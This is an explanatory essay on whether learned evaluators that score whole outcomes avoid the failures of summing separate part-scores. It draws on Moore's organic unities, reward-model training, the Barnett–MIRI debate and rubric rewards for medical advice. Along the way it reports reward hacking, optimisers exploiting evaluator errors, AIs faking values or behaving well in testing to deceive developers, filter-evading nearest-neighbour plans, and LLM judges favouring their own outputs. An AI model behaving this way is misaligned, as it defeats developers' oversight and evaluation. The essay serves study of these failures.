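# Whether learned evaluators of whole outcomes escape the failure of scoring parts separately

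## The objection to scoring parts separately

An evaluator is a function that scores the quality of an outcome, such as an essay, a plan or a position in a board game. An optimiser is a procedure that searches for outcomes with high scores. Much of machine learning pairs the two. The easiest evaluator to build is a component-wise scorer, which scores each part or criterion separately and adds the results. According to an objection from moral philosophy, such a sum can be badly wrong because the value of some outcomes depends on how their parts combine.

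Neural networks seem to avoid the failure of scoring parts separately, because they can give a complete outcome one score or verdict without adding up scores for its parts. They may still misjudge combinations, particularly those missing from their training data, and an optimiser may find and exploit the ones they overrate.

### Moore's principle

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole cannot be found by adding up the values of its parts, and that the two amounts stand in "no regular proportion". He was writing about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody perceives it, and that consciousness alone cannot have much value either, since being conscious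 of something is often indifferent or even bad. Yet he thought that being conscious of something beautiful has great value, far more than the sum of the two. Moore called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers now call such wholes organic unities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) puts the view in symbols. Admiring contemplation has a value *a*, the existence of the beautiful thing has a value *b*, and the two together are worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* belongs to the whole and to neither part. Other philosophers prefer to say that a part changes in value when it enters the whole, so that *a* becomes *a* + *c*. Both accounts give the same total, so the choice between them doesn't affect an evaluator that returns only a total.

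Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) collects further cases. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. A wrongdoer's suffering is bad and so was the wrong, but Moore held that the two together are less bad than the wrong left unpunished. Pleasure is ordinarily good, but pleasure at another person's pain seems bad. Simply adding up the values of the parts would imply that a spectator who enjoys someone's suffering improves the situation.

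One can deny that the malicious pleasure was ever a good part, because "being pleased" has no value until one knows what the pleasure is about. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* argues against counting Schadenfreude as an organic unity, and Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the general view that a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. This dispute is about what ultimately bears value, and it matters less for evaluators than one might expect, because a component-wise scorer adds up only the parts its designers listed. If the true bearer of value is "pleasure at another's pain" and the list has only "pleasure" and "pain", the scorer goes wrong even if a sum over different parts would be right.

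### Additive value and the interaction

Suppose an outcome can contain part A, part B, both or neither, and write *v* for its true value. The function *v* is additive if it equals a baseline plus a fixed amount for each part present. Adding B must then raise the value by the same amount whether or not A is there. The interaction measures how far this fails:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction between A and B is the gain from B when A is present, v(AB) − v(A), minus the gain from B when A is absent, v(B) − v(neither). Geneticists compute the same quantity when they ask whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. In *The geometry of G × E*, it is the coefficient on the product of gene and environment. If an outcome with neither part is worth nothing, the interaction is the *c* of Moore's organic unities. More generally, it is the part of a whole's value that no sum of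 separate values for its components can reproduce.

The formula requires a value for A without B, but some parts cannot exist that way. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity is significant only for, roughly, divisions in which parts and wholes can both exist independently. The politeness of a letter, unlike one of its paragraphs, cannot exist on its own, so evaluating a feature like this requires comparing complete letters that differ in it.

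A small shopping problem shows the damage. A alone is worth 1, B alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 10, so the interaction is 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 8. A costs 1, B costs 2, and the budget is 6. Separate pairs add to one another, as do leftover single items. Four baskets use up the budget:

| Basket | Additive score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Six A's | 6 | 6 |
| Four A's and one B | 5 | 13 |
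| Two A's and two B's | 4 | 20 |
| Three B's | 3 | 3 |

An optimiser using the additive score buys six A's, for a true value of 6. It rejects the two pairs, which are worth 20, because their additive score is only 4.

Better weights do not help. Let each A score *a* points and each B score *b*. Two pairs beat six A's only if 2a + 2b > 6a, which means b > 2a. They beat three B's only if 2a + 2b > 3b, which means b < 2a. No weights satisfy both conditions. A scorer that gave less credit for each repeated item could be tuned to choose two pairs at this budget, but it would still give a second A the same credit in every basket, even though a second A is worth 9 when the basket already holds two B's and 1 when it holds no B's.

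Adding a new item to the list, "an A with a B", worth 8 points of its own, does help. This is easy with two parts, but twenty parts make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and somebody has to know in advance which of them matter. A learned evaluator is attractive because it might pick up the combinations that matter from examples, without anyone writing them down.

### Interactions that rescaling removes, and reversals

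Some interactions depend only on the scale of measurement. For example, if a message's chance of arriving is the product of its chances of crossing two links, improving the second link helps more when the first is good, which is an interaction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the interaction.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example from driving. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, but they save different amounts of time, so whether starting speed "interacts" with the increase depends on whether one measures speed or time. They call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale removes it, and complain that other experimental psychologists have mostly forgotten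 the distinction.

The choice of scale affects results in real data. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, studied about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. When height was measured in centimetres, the effect of a genetic score for height differed significantly between men and women (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹). On a logarithmic scale, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.09). Across 32 traits, some power or logarithmic transformation removed 46% of the significant interactions with sex.

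No rescaling can remove a reversal, in which adding a part helps in one setting and harms in another. Pleasure, for example, makes an outcome better when it is taken in a friend's success and worse when it is taken in a stranger's pain. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a crossing interaction of this kind determines the order of the values, which stays the same under every order-preserving transformation. If B raises the value without A and lowers it with A, it does so on any such scale, whereas in a sum B's effect has the same sign with or without A.

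Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, uses an example to prove that a weighted sum of separate parts cannot always give the right yes-or-no verdict. A bomb is controlled by two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, and goes off if they point in opposite directions. Both are now up. Two villains, each unaware of the other, plan to flip one switch each at midnight, but guards may stop either of them. Panic is therefore appropriate if exactly one villain succeeds. Let x₁ be 1 if the London villain succeeds and −1 if not, let x₂ do the same for Chicago, and suppose that a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is negative exactly when there is no need to panic. If both villains succeed, w₁ + w₂ must be negative. If neither does, −w₁ − w₂ must be negative. Adding these two conditions gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. Including a constant term does not help, because the two safe cases require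 it to be negative and the two dangerous cases require it to be zero or greater.

Computer scientists call this pattern "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of a function that a network with a single layer of weights cannot compute. Keeling also gives the additivist's answer, that the real reason to panic was the coming explosion, not the villains' movements. That is a fair reply in ethics, and for a scorer it amounts to the same repair as in the shopping problem, where somebody has to put the right combination on the list.

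The shopping problem contains no reversal, since relabelling the values 0, 1, 1 and 10 as 0, 1, 1 and 2 keeps their order and makes them add perfectly. The interaction still did harm because the buyer was totalling pairs and paying for them, so the amounts mattered as well as the order. A removable interaction can therefore mislead an optimiser that trades value against cost, while a reversal misleads even a judge who only has to rank. Reversals are also the stricter test of an evaluator, because a network that only adds up its inputs and passes the total through a rising curve will show removable interactions but never a reversal.

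### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The most common way to build a learned evaluator is to ask people to compare. A person sees two outputs, two answers to the same question for example, and picks the better one. A reward model is a neural network that learns from many such choices to give each output a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the usual formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between them into a probability:

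P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Each comparison pushes the preferred output's score up and the other's down. The push is strong when the model ranked the pair the wrong way round and very weak when it already gave the preferred output a high probability of being chosen.

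This has two consequences for interactions. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. And when nearly everyone agrees, their choices give only a poor estimate of the gap, because a gap of 5 means 99.3% agreement and a gap of 9 means 99.99%. Almost anyone would take an A with a B over an A alone, so that choice doesn't show whether the pair is worth 6 or 10. Finding out would require asking people to choose between the pair and, say, eight A's.

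A second network, the policy, then learns to produce outputs that score highly. It generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats many times, mostly without a person looking at the outputs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the full loop as four phases: collecting behaviour, eliciting preferences, fitting the reward and optimising the policy, after which the new policy's behaviour is used for further comparisons.

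### Judgments of wholes, scores for steps

None of this guarantees that the reward model evaluates whole outcomes. People judge whole outputs, but designers decide separately how the network computes r₁ and r₂, and they have often chosen a sum.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, are the best-known example. They trained policies to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Contractors, who had read a description of the task one or two sentences long, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better of each pair. The judgments were thus about clips. The network, however, gave a score to each time step, based on what the agent observed and did at that step, and the score of a clip was the total:

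r(clip) = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step k)

The sigmoid formula used the sum of each clip's step scores, so two clips with the same steps in a different order receive the same score. If viewers want a robot to put down a cup before it pours, the sum can reflect that preference only if the observation at the moment of pouring shows where the cup is.

Scoring each step separately often captures what matters in a sequence, which largely explains why the method worked. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot was doing repeated backflips and landing upright. The network can combine features within a step in any way, and a robot's position and velocity reflect much of its recent history. In the Atari games, each score depended on the last four observations, which added a little more history. The evaluator could therefore learn interactions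 within a step but could not represent any between distant steps, whatever the labels contained. Christiano and colleagues recognized this limitation and noted that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could score a whole sequence.

According to *SP3O* (2026), most methods that learn from preferences between segments of behaviour still assume that people compare total rewards. The paper repeats an objection from 2022 that when two segments have equal totals, people may well prefer the one that ends in a better position. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts comparisons of entire trajectories, but scores each trajectory by the probability that the policy would produce its actions. That probability is a product with one factor per step, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan,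 Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that rewards which depend only on the current moment cannot express preferences about patterns over time.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of reward network fitted to the same human preferences. The first adds up scores for separate steps. The second is a recurrent network, in which the score for a step also depends on earlier steps. The third, which the paper introduces, is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and it also weights each step according to the whole clip. On four maze tasks with a simulated ant, policies trained on the summed scores averaged 20, compared with 24 for the recurrent network, 49 for the transformer and 59 for the task's true reward. On robot-arm tasks the averages were much closer together, at 73 for the summed scores, 69 for the recurrent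 network, 75 for the transformer and 79 for the true reward.

The maze result suggests that the equal-weight sum lost information contained in the labels. It does not isolate the effect of interactions, because the three networks also differ in other ways, and the figures measure the policies, not the accuracy of the evaluators. The recurrent network's results suggest that a flexible architecture is not enough. It could represent dependence between steps, but it gained little in the mazes and did worse than the equal-weight sum with the robot arms.

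Reward models for chatbots are usually free of the constraint because they take the prompt and the complete answer and return one number. But developers can reintroduce the sum by scoring answers against a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria, and adding up the scores.

### Four questions about an evaluator

Whether an evaluator can represent interactions depends on its design, and one can often find out by analyzing that design. A sum of scores over time steps cannot represent an interaction between distant steps, except through traces that the earlier step leaves in later observations. A large network that takes the whole outcome as input at once can represent almost any interaction.

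The direct test of whether a learned evaluator has learned interactions between parts is to have it score outcomes with only A, only B, both, and neither, then compare the interaction in its scores with the interaction in people's judgments. High overall agreement with people is weaker evidence, because if strong interactions are rare in the test set, an evaluator that simply adds up scores for the parts will agree with people nearly all the time.

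A third issue is whether the evaluator generalizes to unseen combinations, meaning parts that each occur in the training data but never together. Suppose the data contain many outcomes with A and many with B, but none with both. Values of 2, 10 and −5 for the pair all fit the data perfectly. The evaluator will still return a number, but because nobody judged the pair, that number comes from the network's built-in tendencies and what it has learned about similar cases.

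Finally, an evaluator that is accurate on average may not stay accurate when a policy optimises against it. Optimisation favours the highest scores, and outcomes that the evaluator overrates are over-represented among those. If a thousand equally good outcomes are scored with independent, normally distributed, mean-zero errors, the top scorer will on average be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. Training makes the problem worse because the policy drifts towards outputs unlike any that people compared, an effect that later research measured in chatbot reward models.

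In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the video game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program made these comparisons using the game's real score. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to win any, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. To prevent this, the researchers kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed, so that its new behaviour was judged too.

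## Using a language model's judgments as the value function

A language model can judge a whole outcome from a description, so nobody has to list the parts or collect comparisons for the purpose. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this went a long way towards solving the problem of specifying a function that gives the value of any outcome, which safety researchers had treated as hard. He addressed the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had spent years writing about the dangers of getting such a function wrong. All three replied that he had misread them, and he made the same complaint about them.

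### The burning building and the missing boredom

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. Its user defines a score for possible futures, and the device keeps resetting time until a high-scoring future happens. The device does not understand English, so a user in a wheelchair who wants to get his mother out of a burning building holds up her photograph and sets the score to her distance from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The device also has a Regret Button, which gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses it. That fails too, because a flaming beam flattens him before he can reach the button, and a future in which he never presses it scores very well.

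The wish in this story failed because the score left out survival altogether. Distance and survival do interact, since being far from the fire is worth nothing to a dead woman, but a plain sum of points for each would still have ranked the rescue above the explosion. Yudkowsky's point was that the score would need to include many other things too. A mother who comes out alive but horribly burned is a worse result than one who comes out unharmed, and nobody could write down every such judgment in advance. In a note he added in 2024, he said that the essay was about how much information it takes to specify human values, not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

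Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes a stronger claim, which does depend on interactions. He wrote that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless: "A single blow and all value shatters." Without boredom, the best future might be one perfect experience repeated forever, and if consciousness were not valued, machines might keep making real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

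A sum of several positive amounts cannot fall to zero when only one of them is lost. Suppose the value of a good future, V, is the sum of separate amounts for novelty, consciousness and everything else. If losing novelty alone brings the total to zero, novelty must contribute all of V. If losing consciousness alone also does so, consciousness must contribute V too, and everything else, including love and friendship, would have to be worth −V. If a future lacking either or both is worth nothing, the interaction between novelty and consciousness is V − 0 − 0 + 0, the future's entire value. Moore's beautiful object that nobody perceives is a small example of the same kind of interaction.

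The boredom case also shows that if a scorer rates moments separately and adds up the ratings, the total is highest when every moment is a copy of the top-rated one. Changing the ratings only changes which moment gets copied. Such a sum can't express a preference for variety, because that preference is about how moments combine.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett distinguished having an accurate model of human values from what he called value identification. An AI's model might be of no use to anyone, because the AI could lie about it or stay silent. Value identification requires an explicit function that people can query about any outcome and could, in principle, connect to an optimiser. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected this to be hard, mainly because human values are complex. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy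 task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because the objective left out everything else Mickey cared about.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Barnett observed that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, generally does what users mean rather than what they literally typed, and can tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. Anyone can read its answers. He concluded that people would soon be able to ask a later model that handles both images and text whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate value function, meaning one about as good as human judgment. On this view, the complexity of value shows that machines have to learn values from people, but it is little evidence of how hard the learning is.

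OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict a vast quantity of human writing and then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. Nobody labelled outcomes to train it as an evaluator. Its moral judgments therefore draw on opinions that people had written down for other reasons and on the raters' idea of a good answer, which makes it a different kind of evaluator from a reward model.

Barnett acknowledged that a function that picks out good outcomes does not make any AI care about bringing them about, and he left open how hard that problem is. When pressed for a concrete plan, he accepted a rough version in which the language model's judgments serve as the reward for training a second system that acts in the world. He put the chance that this general approach would work for AI of roughly human ability at more than 50%, assuming that researchers also found a way to make the second system care about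 the right thing. He expected superintelligent systems to need more, partly because optimising a human-level specification to the extreme might bring out strange errors.

His evidence bears on interactions only indirectly, because he described how GPT-4 behaves in conversation and did not compare its verdicts with people's on outcomes containing A, B, both and neither. GPT-4 must handle some combinations, since it would soon sound foolish if it missed, for example, that "she is out of the building" is good news only if she is alive. But people have written about fires and rescues many times, and sensible answers about familiar combinations are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar combinations are easier to study in Delphi, a language model trained specifically on people's moral judgments. In practice, a language model also judges a description of an outcome, which may leave out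 something important. If the description says that the mother is now 100 metres from the fire and omits that she is dead, the evaluator has the same information as the Outcome Pump.

### Faces without a list of features

A year before Barnett, Grace (2022) questioned the fragility claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by comparing values with faces. Grace argued that one could call faces fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But leaving out a part is the kind of mistake people make when working from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone lists human values without boredom. Networks that learn from photographs rarely make this mistake. Grace printed eight unselected portraits from a website that generates faces of nonexistent people, and reported that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen, though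 one had consisted of neon green goo.

Grace concluded that Yudkowsky had shown only that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero. A network trained on a lot of data is more likely to be slightly wrong in many places, and Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about such errors.

The comparison is better evidence about interactions than the example of the nose suggests. In a convincing portrait, the eyes match, the shadows fall the same way, and the neck looks about as old as the forehead. A program that took each feature from a different photograph could make every feature plausible and still produce an unconvincing face. The network behind the website learned these dependencies from complete photographs, without a list of features or human ratings of faces. A second network learned to tell generated pictures from real photographs, and the first learned to produce pictures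 that the second could not distinguish from real ones.

Yudkowsky has said that small errors are not harmless. He wrote that if one had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses the passage in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, points out that nothing in the argument keeps it from applying to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life of ideal experiences inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a future without value. By the same argument, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure would ruin the future for each other. One can accept this, or take it as a sign that the argument proves too much. Grace allows that an AI might merely pretend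 to have the values its developers wanted, and that learned values will never match human ones exactly. It is not known how close the match needs to be.

### The replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger mostly replied that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. Yudkowsky said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict which things people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. Soares cited the abstract of the 2016 paper, according to which a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger said that MIRI had never considered a usable value function an important part of the problem.

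Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But an AI with the wrong goal can still predict well and behave well in every training case. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, writes that reality doesn't "hit back" against goals that fit the tested cases but fail on a wider range. Other participants objected that developers choose the training signal and can penalise bad choices as readily as bad predictions. Developers can do this only for choices they see and can assess, so the objection doesn't settle what happens in the wider range of cases.

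This reply doesn't depend on interactions between the parts of an outcome. It would apply equally if the evaluator were flawless, or if value really were a sum. It also doesn't refute Barnett's narrower claim, because he had already conceded that a value function doesn't make an AI care.

Another objection is that the evaluator matters but GPT-4 is not a good one, because a model of human verdicts is only a proxy for what people value. Soares recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI considers whether its goal is to produce what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It can find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. The two goals agree on every example that people judge correctly, so a network cannot learn from those examples which goal it should track.

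Some failures of a proxy involve single features. If raters like long answers too much, both a model of their verdicts and a component-wise scorer will overrate length. The deceptive example is different because it combines an attractive appearance with a bad result. Persuasive presentation makes people more likely to adopt a plan, which is good if the plan is sound and bad if it is harmful. A network that judges whole outcomes can represent this difference, but raters who have just been persuaded by a harmful plan will rate it higher, so a network trained on their labels will learn that persuasive presentation improves harmful plans too.

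The third objection is that a language model's verdicts may not be good enough to optimize for. Yudkowsky's standard for an AI that would run the future without human correction was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Soares argued that answering moral dilemmas as well as an average person does not identify anything "robustly worth optimizing for", and that ordinary people could not identify it directly either. Careful people might do so indirectly, by directing a machine to follow the results of human deliberation, but then small flaws in a language model's imitation of that deliberation could compound into large differences in the outcome. As a partial test, Soares proposed training a model only on text up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it proposes such an indirect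 scheme. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass.

Barnett answered that extrapolated volition was an ideal to hope for, and that human-level moral judgment would be enough to avoid catastrophe. He could cite Yudkowsky, who has said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means it is difficult to build a powerful AI that doesn't kill everyone. Which standard an evaluator must meet depends on its use. If it ranks the plans of a limited assistant, it can be wrong about the ideal civilisation without doing much damage, but the same error would do much damage if it were choosing the ideal civilisation.

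This last objection overlaps with the problem of unseen combinations, but here people lack the relevant experience too, not just the network. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no training data could fully mark the boundary of "good", because people have not imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them first. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith also quotes, gives a reason to expect those arguments to be difficult. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all agree that charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because they fitted their theories to the same everyday cases, but their ideal worlds have almost nothing in common. An evaluator that matched every everyday judgment could therefore agree with any of these groups about other cases.

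### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

Soares had also answered Grace's comparison on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The remark depends on the difference between two ways of using a network that has learned about faces. A generator produces typical samples, which look like people. A face detector gives any image a score, and an optimiser can adjust the pixels to maximise that score. Images made this way from classifiers tend to look bizarre. The best-known ones, from Google's DeepDream program of 2015, are crowded with eyes and pieces of animals.

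A detector can score such images highly and still recognize faces very well. In its training photographs, strong evidence of an eye nearly always came with one nose, one mouth and at most one other eye. It could learn to raise the score for each additional sign of a face, since it had no example from which to learn that forty eyes are too many. This does not make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. But an optimiser that can change every pixel can produce combinations of features that no photograph contains, and it will keep any combination that raises the score.

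Some participants in the debate thought Soares's test was unfair, because nobody produces portraits by maximising a detector's output. Setting a face generator's random inputs to zero gives a central example, which is a perfectly normal face. The reply was that a value function serves a different purpose from a portrait generator. Someone who wants an excellent essay, rather than a typical one, needs a judge that gives its highest marks to essays that really are excellent. Grace's faces show that networks can learn a complicated pattern from examples, including how its parts interact, but not that a learned score stays accurate at its maximum, which an optimiser needs from a value function.

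An evaluator can pass a random check and still fail when an optimiser searches for the highest score. Suppose it is right about every outcome except one in a million, and gives those exceptions, which are worthless, the highest score of all. A person who checks a thousand random outcomes has about a 0.1% chance of finding an exception. An optimiser that searches ten million random outcomes with the same evaluator will find about ten on average, and has only about a 0.005% chance of finding none. If it finds any, it will choose one of them because they score highest.

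Carlsmith argues more generally that a slightly wrong score may correlate with true value among the outcomes people normally consider, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space. If the correlation breaks down there, the outcome with the maximum score is on average no better than one picked at random. He adds that this is not a proof, because it leaves open when and why the correlation breaks down. Researchers have measured this for chatbot reward models. Yudkowsky now describes the danger in similar terms, in a comment that Carlsmith quotes in a later essay. He says that current methods are too crude to produce the near miss of human values that the old fragility thesis imagined. He expects an AI to get some terms of the value function roughly right on the training cases, but to have a maximum elsewhere that is far from what its designers hoped for.

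Search can also be less extreme. A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary plans by score and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. If one ordinary plan in a million blows up the building, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan, even if the evaluator gives explosions the highest score. But it seldom finds a plan much better than the best ordinary ones. People seem to hold back in a similar way. Someone looking for a partner does not usually search for the person who would make them feel most strongly that they had found one, and would be wary of anyone who seemed designed to produce that feeling.

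The one-in-a-million example treats errors as rare and unrelated to what the optimiser produces. When a language model judges the work of language models, its errors may be related to what they produce. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models score summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above those by others, although human judges considered them equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference for it grew stronger.

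That preference is a serious defect in an evaluator. If the policy is a similar model, then from the start of training its outputs resemble the ones the judge overrates. Optimisation would then reward the policy for writing like the judge. The finding doesn't establish that interactions are to blame, since the judge could be adding a fixed bonus for its own style to an otherwise sound verdict. But it does weigh against Barnett's inference that if a model gives sensible answers about outcomes, it is an adequate value function. Telling good outcomes from bad ones is easier than telling which of two competent answers is better, and an optimiser that has already found competent work depends on the harder comparison.

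### Rejecting dangerous options

An evaluator whose only job is to reject bad actions may not need to stay accurate under a search for the best possible future. Carlsmith defends this idea in his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives and that superintelligent ones will therefore destroy humanity. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably produce a future of almost no value, but he denies that developers have to build AIs with such goals. They could aim for AIs that follow instructions and reliably reject what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

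Carlsmith argues that classifying an unfamiliar photograph of a cat correctly requires a less exact concept of "cat" than creating the most cat-like image possible, because the classifier doesn't search for the image that best fits its concept. Similarly, an honest person discards the dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Carlsmith imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Such an AI is unsafe only if it meets a situation where the two concepts differ and the difference leads to something catastrophic. Two people whose ideas of honesty differ slightly can usually trust each other in a new situation.

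This lowers the standard, but the AI still searches for the most profitable plan its filter will allow, which in effect includes searching for profitable plans that the filter wrongly allows. If there are 5,000 dangerous plans more profitable than any safe one, and the filter independently catches 999 in every thousand, about five get through and the AI picks one of them. AI safety researchers call a version of this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, in which a rule blocks one harmful route to a goal and the optimiser takes the most similar route that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith counts it among the main difficulties for his proposal. He thinks it is less severe for AIs of intermediate ability, because people can restrict their options and test them at the level of ability at which they will be used. He also warns that an AI might behave well in testing to mislead its developers,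 and that systems able to destroy the world need far higher reliability than image classifiers. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange and poorly understood motives to keep such a system safe.

Filters, like value functions, need to evaluate wholes. An office assistant may have permission to read confidential files and to email outsiders. Each action is acceptable alone, so a filter that checks actions one at a time will pass both, even when the assistant emails a confidential file's contents to a competitor. A filter that reads the complete plan can reject the combination. Whether it does so for a pair of actions that never appeared together in its training data depends on how it generalizes.

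## Medical advice scored by the criterion and as a whole

Developers already train language models on other language models' judgments. In medicine, the evaluator usually scores each criterion separately. A prompted model, called the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points. The judge can also read the same criteria and give the whole answer one score. Researchers have trained models both ways with identically worded criteria, so any difference in the results comes from how the verdicts were combined.

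### Two ways to use a rubric

A program can't check whether medical advice is good the way it can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed using rubrics for questions whose answers a program can't check. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways.

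In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list of criteria with their labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights.

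One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Three of the seven criteria cover stating the cautious dose, explaining it and avoiding the risk of overcorrection. The other four cover the formula, the arithmetic, the patient's measurements and what they indicate. Suppose one answer does the arithmetic perfectly but recommends all 780, while another gives the right dose and the reason in two sentences, with no working. With the weights above, a generous judge would award the first answer 2.7 of the 5.3 available points and the second 2.6.

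Giving the dose more weight would rank these two answers correctly. But correct working would still earn the same credit whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, even though it makes a safe recommendation more useful and a dangerous one more convincing.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each kind of reward. Implicit aggregation did best overall, and they warned that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". They measured medical performance on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, a policy scored 35.9% when trained with a judge that saw the rubric and gave an overall rating, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no criteria. The rubric therefore helped even though the judge didn't add up separate scores. But HealthBench itself adds up points for separate criteria, so a policy that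 had only learned to collect points could do well on it.

### Higher coverage and less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looks for this problem by grading answers on criteria not used in training. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical questions whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge, Doubao-mini, scored them. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the researchers used three random seeds.

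A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the policies on two scales. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which are the same kind of criteria as in training. Appropriateness is the score on a much shorter list that physicians agreed on, with about two criteria per question. These ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. For the smaller model, the results were:

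| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before rubric training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria grouped, and all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' own method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The grouped version sorts the original criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric uses the same groups but rewrites each as a short paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

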